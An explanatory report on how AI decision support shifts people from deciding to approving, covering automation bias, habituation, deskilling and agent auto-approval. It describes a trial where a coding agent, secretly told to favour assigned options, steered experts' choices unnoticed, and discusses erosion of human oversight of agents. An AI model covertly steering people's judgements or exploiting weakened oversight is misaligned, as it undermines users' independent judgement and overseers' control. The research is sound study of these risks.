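# How AI-Assisted Decisions Fail in Use: Changing Human Roles, Narrow Metrics and Habituation During Pilots

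## What AI decision support is and how it enters daily work

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, ranking or alert to inform a decision that the person formally makes. Doctors use such systems to check prescriptions and read scans, recruiters to sort applications, judges to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and insurers to screen claims. The software may be a set of hand-written rules, a statistical model that learned from past cases, or a large language model like those behind chatbots. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict how inpatients' illnesses would progress or what risks they faced.

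Organisations that introduce these tools usually say that a person still makes the decision. The value of that assurance depends on what happens between the tool displaying its output and the person recording a decision. A single medical consultation includes all of these steps.

### A consultation in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a supervised internship year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, the tool Penda built to catch these officers' mistakes. The officer types the patient's complaint, history, tests, diagnosis and medicines into an electronic record. Each time the officer moves on from an important field, the software sends everything typed so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language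 model, with a prompt containing a summary of treatment guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing.

Korom and colleagues illustrate a case in which an officer had prescribed an antibiotic that the patient did not need. The input was the typed record, and the recommendation was a red flag. After reviewing the flag, the officer made the final decision to remove the antibiotic, but could have acknowledged the flag and kept the drug. The outcome is whether a patient then gets better. The software does not have this information, which Penda gathers separately through routine follow-up calls.

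Most consultations bring no confirmation that the decision was right, but occasionally the outcome is known quickly. Michigan Public (2026), a US broadcaster, reported on an officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard a telltale whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She said that on any other day the child would have gone home.

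The timing of advice matters a good deal. Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda moved the check earlier and chose a fast model over slower ones that reason for longer, so that advice would arrive while the officer could still act on it.

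### Alerts, scores, lists, drafts and agents

AI Consult works mainly by *alert*, staying in the background until some condition holds and then interrupting. Prescribing software does much the same. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. It warned users after they entered a suspect drug, and they could then either remove the drug or give a reason and prescribe it anyway.

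A *score* is a number, such as the estimated chance that a patient will develop sepsis. Somebody must choose the level at which staff have to respond before it leads to any particular action. A *ranked list* sets the order in which people look at cases. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that tested software for moving suspicious X-rays up the queue. Ranking is perhaps the hardest form of decision support to challenge, because it leaves low-ranked cases waiting without giving staff a specific recommendation to reject.

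A *drafted decision*, such as a reply to a patient, a letter refusing an insurance claim or a change to a program's code, needs only a person's approval. An *agent* carries out a task in several steps and stops at certain points for a person's approval. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that laboratories pilot such agents with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. However, one approval can cover much later work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) catalogues ways agents fail their users, including permissions that stay in force after the conditions for granting them have changed.

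These forms also differ in whether the person makes a judgement before seeing the AI's output. AI Consult comments on a judgement that the officer has already typed, whereas a score or a draft often arrives before the person has formed any view. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) divide a decision into gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. They argue that designers who mean to support people often automate the analysis unintentionally. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, but the division is useful because a tool can leave the choice to a person and still do all of the analysis.

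### From laboratory test to rollout

Developers usually begin by testing the model on past cases with known answers. They report figures such as *recall*, the share of true cases that the model flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are true. Another common figure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Careful developers repeat the test on data from other sites and later years, because patients, working habits and record-keeping differ between organisations.

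The next step may be a *silent trial*, or shadow mode. The model runs on live data in the real workplace, but staff do not see its output. The NHS chest X-ray project started this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a six-stage path for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs, recommends using the silent stage to check for missing data, delays and poor *calibration*, meaning whether a predicted risk of 20% comes true about 20% of the time. It leaves overrides and automation bias to the next stage, when clinicians first see the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations from 2015 to 2025. They overwhelmingly reported AUC, precision and similar technical figures, with much less on how people and software interact. This is partly unavoidable, because staff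 can neither rely too heavily on nor learn to ignore an output they do not see.

A *pilot* is a limited trial deployment that an organisation runs before deciding on wider use. Staff now see the output and act on it. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* reports that pilots in health care typically assess whether a new practice is feasible, acceptable to staff and suited to their routine, and argues that many AI pilots should also test accuracy on local data and across groups of patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early live studies, under which researchers should cover clinical usefulness, safety and human factors and prepare for larger trials. A randomised trial may follow the pilot. *Rollout* means extending the tool to ordinary use across the organisation, ideally with continued monitoring. *Implementing Artificial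 Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that hospitals specify beforehand what evidence of safety, benefit and fit would justify expansion, and that they remain free to revise the tool or stop.

In 2019 and 2020 Penda installed rule-based reminders. Together with other quality work, they raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda introduced the first AI Consult, which officers could ask for feedback by pressing a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, found no unsafe advice and scored 85 of the outputs above neutral. Yet officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and in many cases did not follow correct advice. In January 2025 Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically, then gave it to half of the clinicians while the rest worked as before. Independent physicians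 who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. (Several of the study's authors work for Penda or OpenAI.) *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of 9,691 patients, with treatment failure within 14 days as the main outcome. Over those two years the main measure changed from the quality of the advice to its uptake, then to errors in the notes, and only in the last trial to patients' health.

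Few organisations go so far. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after introduction. ASTP points out that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models, so these shares overstate how thoroughly hospitals check their AI. Published evidence is also limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and included just 18 studies, only some of which followed a system in live use. It left out unpublished hospital and vendor reports, so there may be more monitoring than its count suggests.

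### Overrides, reliance and proxies

An *override* is a final human decision that differs from the system's recommendation. For example, a doctor might override a drug interaction alert and keep the drug because the patient has taken the combination safely for years. That decision may well be right, so a high override rate can mean poor advice, inattentive staff or both.

*Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong and the person would otherwise have been right. For example, a GP picks the correct drug, sees a wrong suggestion and switches. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, favours measuring over-reliance by counting these switches, a method that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. This requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the system's output, so it can't be done when the system shows its output first.

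*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to discount evidence against it. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. An *error of omission* is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous dose because no alert appeared. In the simulation by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed a prescribing error in 49% of scenarios without decision support, and in 78% when the software failed to flag the error and raised a false alarm about another drug.

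The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. In one experiment it cites, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Some studies reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure made people depend more on automation, and others found the reverse.

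*Disuse* is ignoring or abandoning a system, even when it is right. For example, a nurse who mutes every fall alarm will also miss the alarm for a real fall. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a frequent cause, but disuse can also occur when the advice is good. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues and rated 92% of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers had not followed the advice at all in 23% of cases.

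A *proxy* is a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters, such as the quality of clinical notes in place of patients' recovery. In the Penda trial, officers with AI Consult wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan, so the tool would have looked clearly successful if judged by the notes alone. But treatment failed in about 2% of patients with or without the tool, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Because failures were so rare, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

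### Role change, narrow metrics and habituation

Decision support can fail after its introduction in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first is *role change*, a change in what the person does. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to "AI reviewer". This shift from deciding to approving can happen while the job description stays the same. It doesn't require long exposure, because software that drafts the diagnosis changes the clinician's work from the first day.

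*Narrow metrics* become a problem when the tool or its users optimise a proxy that only partly tracks the goal. Even an attentive reviewer may not catch this, because the reviewer may be pursuing the same proxy. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a live system whose service indicators stayed green while its outputs became more generic and occasionally wrong.

*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt, alert or recommendation because they have seen it many times. Penda's developers worried about this from the start. When they set the threshold for red alerts too low in testing, the tool interrupted too often, and they expected officers to begin ignoring it. Even an officer whose duties and targets have not changed may read the two-hundredth red alert with less care than the second. A break from the tool might restore that care, but it would not fix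 a system designed to improve the wrong measure.

Real data seldom show clearly which effect is at work. During Penda's 2025 study, the share of visits that drew an initial red flag fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that officers had learned to avoid mistakes before the software could flag them. That would be a good effect of exposure, the opposite of habituation. But the software checks only what officers type, so the fall could also come from officers learning which entries keep the light green, which would be a narrow-metric failure. The physicians who rated the visits also worked from the notes, so their ratings cannot fully settle which explanation is right.

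A system can be accurate and still suffer all three failures. Accuracy measures how often the output matches a reference answer, but it doesn't show who formed the judgement, whether the reference answer was the right target, or how carefully people check the output. In an invented example, a tool errs in 4 of 100 cases, and a reviewer new to the tool catches 3 of the 4 errors. If the same reviewer catches only 1 after six months, the errors that get through rise from 1 to 3 per 100 cases, while the tool's accuracy stays at 96%. High accuracy may contribute to the decline in checking, since people tend to monitor highly reliable automated systems poorly, as AHRQ notes.

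## How people move from making decisions to approving them

Staff tend to become approvers through steps that each look sensible at the time, and few organisations intend the result. A hypothetical claims handler at an insurer spends 12 minutes reading each file and deciding whether to pay, and gets through 35 claims in a seven-hour day. The insurer then installs a tool that processes each file first and recommends paying, refusing or investigating, with reasons. The handler's formal duty stays the same, but the tool now determines which facts appear at the top of the screen and which options are listed. The handler can easily forget an option that isn't listed, such as paying part of the claim.

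Once the screen shows a recommendation, the handler looks for something wrong with it instead of working out what should happen to the claim. This is quicker and doesn't require a view of the case as a whole. Reading the recommendation and recording a decision takes two minutes, and checking it against the file takes another four, so a handler can now complete 70 claims a day. Managers notice that some staff are faster still and set the caseload at 105. Handlers then have an average of four minutes per claim, which is enough time to fully check only half of them.

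By this time agreeing has become easier than disagreeing. The handler can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a reason to reject it, and answer for the rejection if it turns out badly, so approval becomes the normal response. Eventually the insurer may let the tool settle small claims on its own, while the handler checks a list of completed payments for anything odd.

Tools such as AI Consult, which comment only after the person has made a first judgement, skip the opening step. When the output comes first, people find it hard to notice its influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it influenced undergraduates'. The students admitted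 this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

### An experiment with fifty analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or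 ending it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis that each had two defensible answers. Analysts could measure output as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating cost. They could adjust for existing differences between farms or compare how farms changed over time. They could include the full membership or only enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. The recommendation was a fifth decision.

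For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account of the trial on the German trade site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unaltered, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that their agent had an assigned preference. Because the preference was random, any consistent agreement with it had to come from the agent's influence, not the option's merits.

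On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An agent that favoured one option over its rival therefore raised the share of analysts choosing that option by 72 percentage points. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched in 60% of cases, KIberblick reports. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement raised switching by 53 percentage points.

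More often, though, the analyst had no stated position to abandon. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This looks much like the claims handler's change of task, because the analysts were reacting to a proposal before they had formed their own.

The analysts mostly left the agent out of their later accounts. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An organisation would therefore have learned very little from interviews or written reasons about how much its staff deferred to the agent.

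Neither option was wrong, so this is not over-reliance in the usual sense. It may even be sensible for an analyst with no strong view to accept an honest argument for a respectable method. The problem is that readers of the signed report may take it as an independent judgement. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Ten analysts using that agent could therefore agree with one another while providing little more than one opinion.

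The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted that choice by 17 percentage points, which fell short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had less power to detect an effect on the recommendation. The earlier choices may also have largely determined the recommendation, even for an analyst who reached the last step with an open mind. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

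The agent also seems to have helped. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of the trial's analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips determined what the agent favoured but not who had an agent, so differences between the two groups could explain part of this gap. If the agent caused most of it, the agent reduced mistakes and took over judgement calls in the same analyses. A reviewer looking only for mistakes would have seen the improvement but missed that people were no longer making those judgement calls themselves.

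The 86% figure may not apply to other workplaces. Herdağdelen and colleagues instructed their agent to take a side, used one task with synthetic data, and chose people who knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Research experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences between groups.

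### When checking stops being worthwhile

Framing explains how a person comes to start from the system's answer. It does not explain why the person then fails to test it. Part of the explanation may be ordinary cost, as a simple model can illustrate with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong in a given case, *L* the loss that a missed error brings on the reviewer personally, and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the error. Skipping the check costs the reviewer *p* × *L* on average. A reviewer who weighs only these costs will check if

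*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and a missed error takes the reviewer 60 minutes to rework and explain. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the error rate, *p*, is above 4/60, or 6.7%. The organisation loses more because it also bears the complaint, the compensation and the damage to the customer. If its loss is equivalent to 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile for the organisation whenever *p* is above 4/600, or 0.67%. Between those two error rates, the reviewer has no personal reason to make checks that the organisation needs.

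For example, checking 100 cases takes a reviewer 400 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, skipping every check lets three errors through, which take up 180 minutes of the reviewer's time and 1,800 of the organisation's. Even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor deceived about the tool's accuracy therefore saves 220 minutes by not checking.

A more accurate tool can lose an organisation more time if it leads the reviewer to stop checking. When the tool's error rate is 8%, this reviewer checks every case, which takes 400 minutes per 100 cases, and no error gets through. When the error rate falls to 6%, the reviewer stops checking. Six errors per 100 cases then get through, and the organisation loses 3,600 minutes. Without checking, the error rate would have to fall to 0.67% for the loss to be no more than the original 400 minutes.

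Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a pattern of this kind among recruiters in an experiment that predates the current generation of AI agents. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he randomly gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality and had them assess 44 job applications each. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent longer on each application and were less likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation. The difference came mainly from more experienced recruiters, perhaps because they had more to contribute when they made the effort.

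Dell'Acqua's experiment supports the claim that people adjust their effort to the quality they perceive in a tool, so an organisation that introduces a more accurate tool cannot assume that staff will stay as diligent as they were with the old one. This doesn't make poor tools desirable, because a tool can be so bad that human care can't make up for it, or so good that care adds little.

The model is simplified. Reviewers seldom know *p*, and may guess too low after a run of correct recommendations. No check finds every error. Many people also check because they care about the patient or the applicant, which in the model means a larger *L*. And people rarely go from checking everything to checking nothing as soon as the error rate crosses a threshold. But the model still shows why telling staff to stay vigilant may achieve little. An instruction doesn't change *p*, *L* or *c*, while a heavier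 caseload raises *c*, because each minute spent on one file delays the others. If that pressure doubles *c* for a 4-minute check from 4 minutes to 8, checking stops when the error rate falls to 13.3%.

### The price of disagreeing

In most offices, correcting an error takes time even after a check has found it, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose that rejecting a recommendation takes 20 minutes of forms and discussion. Finding an error then saves the reviewer 40 minutes instead of 60, and the error rate below which checking is not worth the reviewer's time rises from 6.7% to 10%. If rejection takes more time than the reviewer would lose from the error, a self-interested reviewer has no reason to check at all.

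An organisation's forms can make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend action on migrants' cases. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained about the tool. According to that report, officials had to give a written explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one. The Home Office said that the tool followed rules and that a person reviewed every recommendation.

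Requiring officials to give written reasons for overriding the tool helps an organisation find the tool's faults. However, officials do not have to give reasons for accepting a recommendation, so a careless rejection takes more effort than a careless acceptance, and the organisation has no record of why anyone agreed. The reported design therefore creates an incentive to accept. Measuring how far officials responded to that incentive would require figures on their decisions with and without the requirement.

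Disagreeing with AI can also expose doctors to legal risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented to mock jurors. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that AI had flagged. In both cases, they sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem. Bettelheim doesn't give the rates for that comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear.

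The cases differed only in whether the AI had agreed with the radiologist; the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same. A doctor reading a scan cannot know whether they or the software will prove correct, but can predict that an error the software also made will be easier to defend. Bernstein worries that doctors will respond with *defensive medicine*, ordering extra scans mainly to protect themselves. They would then approve the AI's flags by ordering a follow-up test for each one, including the false ones. Patients and whoever pays for their care would bear the cost.

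Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Bettelheim also notes separate work by the same group in which double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk. But double-checking takes time, which radiologists may not have if the tool has already raised their caseload.

The law often still treats the doctor as the one who decides. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, said that health care providers in most US states remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause can stay in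 force even if doctors come to do little of the deciding themselves.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended, and for hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular tool. In one of its examples, the software makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to verify those inputs. But legal protection would also lower the doctor's own loss from a missed error (*L* in the model), and so weaken one reason to check. Moving liability to the hospital seems safer if the hospital then gives doctors the time and information to disagree.

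### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described where this progression ends for operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, but could automate only what they understood well enough to specify. This left operators with the rare, hard cases, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

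An operator needs practised skill and current knowledge of the plant's state to take over well, and gets both by running the plant. An operator who steps in twice a year has little recent practice and must first work out what the plant has been doing, often in an emergency. Watching a display doesn't make up for this, because people find it hard to stay attentive when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators learn the least from their ordinary work.

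If a machine has replaced the operator because it decides better and faster, using more information than a person can handle, the operator cannot check its decisions by following its reasoning in real time. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Decision support differs from a chemical plant in that the person usually still handles each case, if only briefly. The argument still applies to the extent that handling a case stops involving judgement. A handler who used to decide 100 claims, ten of them difficult, could learn what an honest claim looks like from the 90 ordinary ones. If the tool takes over those 90, the handler meets the difficult ten without that background. Whether people then lose the ability to do the work unaided has to be measured, but their role changes before any skill declines.

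### Lost oversight or better-placed oversight

Agents make the last step, from approving to monitoring, a setting that users can change for themselves. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can instead switch on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased as well, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch from the agent starting work to its stopping.)

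One interpretation is that users slowly give up oversight as they become comfortable. They approve actions less often, and even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes this more sceptical view of the interruptions, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Data from Anthropic's other customers also suggest this. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where one might expect people to be most careful.

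Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that experienced users supervise differently. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If users had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less over time, but they interrupted more. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

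The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still watch the agent, but weaker evidence that they watch well. Some of the increase may come from users interrupting actions they would once have refused at a permission prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more steering. The reasons for interrupting varied too. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in others they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

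Some of the shift to auto-approval may also just be people changing a default that never suited them. Users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the tool, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. For the staff figures, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to judge whether the sessions had succeeded. Choosing between the interpretations would require knowing how many consequential errors each group of users let through, which neither approvals nor interruptions measure.

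Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user must pursue a goal, permit actions, judge results and foresee consequences all at once. The agent produces material for review, including plans, choices of software tools and long passages of reasoning, faster than a person can read it. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Bainbridge's irony then applies more strongly than in 1983 because, they argue, using agents wears down the attention and judgement that supervision needs.

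*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests that reviewers' loss of attention may reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will weaken the next reviewer's attention further. This loop is a hypothesis. The paper is a position paper that draws together other people's studies, and it does not show the loop operating in a deployed agent.

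Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The difference between results and actions is real, but the usage data are at least some evidence of adaptation, since people changed how they responded to approval prompts.

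Defenders of supervision make a stronger reply, which is that deciding every case was never the best use of a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and organisations should choose by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic similarly opposes rules that would require approval of every action, and wants people to be in a position to intervene when it matters. (It also sells the agents that such rules would slow down.)

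The checking-cost model gives this reply some support. Suppose that 10 of the 100 cases each have a 21% chance of error and the other 90 each have a 1% chance, so the expected total is still 3 errors. A reviewer who checks only the 10 risky cases spends 40 minutes instead of 400 and catches 2.1 of the 3 errors on average. The organisation would still want the other 90 checked, since 1% is above its threshold of 0.67%, but it would lose far more if the reviewer checked none of the 100. The same threshold limits how far the organisation should relax approvals as a tool proves reliable, because an error rate low enough for the reviewer to stop worrying may still be several times too high for the organisation.

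Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. They also want designers to save human attention for decisions that need it, and to group related actions for review. The remaining dispute is over whether people will still be able to judge at the chosen review points, and whether anyone can tell in advance where those points should be. The second doubt is harder to resolve with better scheduling or more rest. In the trial with analysts, an organisation following the advice to concentrate on consequential steps would probably have had its reviewer check the final recommendation. The reviewer would have found competent work and a recommendation that followed from it. The choice between yield per hectare and yield relative to cost, which a coin flip had usually decided, would have looked like a technical detail.

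## What happens to people's own skill

*Deskilling* is losing the ability to do the task without the system. The most obvious cause is that people who approve recommendations all day get out of practice, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

People also get less feedback on their own judgement. A claims handler who refused a claim and then lost the appeal used to learn that their reasoning was wrong. A handler who merely approves the tool's refusal forms no independent view, so a lost appeal shows them only that the tool was wrong.

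A loss of skill can go unnoticed when nobody does the work unaided any more. In a hypothetical example, a doctor finds 70 of every 100 lesions alone and 85 with a detection tool. Some years later the doctor would find only 60 alone, but a better version of the tool keeps the total at 85, so the clinic's records show no change. The decline would become visible only if the tool failed or the doctor faced a kind of lesion that the tool detects poorly.

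### Ability, effort and attention

Someone who does worse with the tool switched off may have lost ability, or may be trying less hard, perhaps because unaided work now feels slow. They may also have changed how they look at a case, for example by waiting for the software's marker instead of searching the whole image. Effort can return the same day if the person has a good reason to try. Lost ability takes practice to rebuild, and a poor search habit may persist even when the person tries hard.

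Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort separately from results in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, half the participants answered five reading questions with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar, and half worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three questions. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group. (Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips.)

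Skipped questions account for a little under half of that gap. Of the questions they attempted, the AI group got about 83% right and the control group about 90%. The remaining difference may not reflect lost ability, because the control group had just practised on five questions that the AI group could hand to the AI.

The other two experiments used fraction problems. In one, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. In the other, the figures were 71% and 77%. The larger gap is probably inflated because the exclusion rules removed more weak participants from the control group. In the better-controlled repeat, the difference in skipping problems was not statistically significant, and the harm was concentrated among people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but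 they chose to work that way and may have differed from the start.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so they can't show whether months of use erode a skill. They do show that unaided results can fall after very brief use of the tool, so a drop that appears as soon as the tool is turned off is weak evidence of a lasting loss.

An experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), tracked people's gaze as they watched videos of colonoscopies, which examine the large bowel with a camera. Viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when detection software was running. That may be efficient if the software marks everything important, but when the software misses something, more of the image is left unsearched.

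Some parts of a skill may also fade sooner than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises aviation research by Casner and colleagues, in which automation left flight crews' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If decision support has a similar effect, people could lose the judgement they need to catch the tool's errors while their routine technique still looks fine.

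### A year of AI treatment planning

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed cancer specialists through their first 12 months with an AI tool for planning radiotherapy (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026). A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing nearby organs. Specialists called dosimetrists draft the plans with doctors and medical physicists. The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, produces a first plan for staff to review and adjust.

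The study covered five sites of a North American hospital system and involved 42 people, including seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, in which staff described their reasoning as they worked. The tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures, as planning was 15% faster and plans were slightly better.

Those measures missed a change that emerged in the sessions. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at manual planning. In an informal exercise run by the researchers, a couple of dosimetrists managed to make a plan without AI but took longer than they used to.

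Trying fewer alternatives is a change in effort, and may be sensible when the AI's first plan is good. The reports of lost speed are more direct evidence about ability, but they depend on people remembering how fast they once were. A year of conversations about fading skill may also have encouraged staff to look for signs of it. But people can also miss such changes, as the analysts who forgot their agent's influence did. The exercise could have helped show whether skill had declined, but it involved very few people, and Ehsan and colleagues report no timings.

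An interview study like this can establish that experienced staff perceived a loss of skill and show how it might have happened. It can also identify signs a hospital could count, such as the number of alternatives people try. But it can't establish how much skill declined, or whether the AI was responsible, without a similar group that didn't use RadPlan. A heavier caseload might have produced some of the same complaints.

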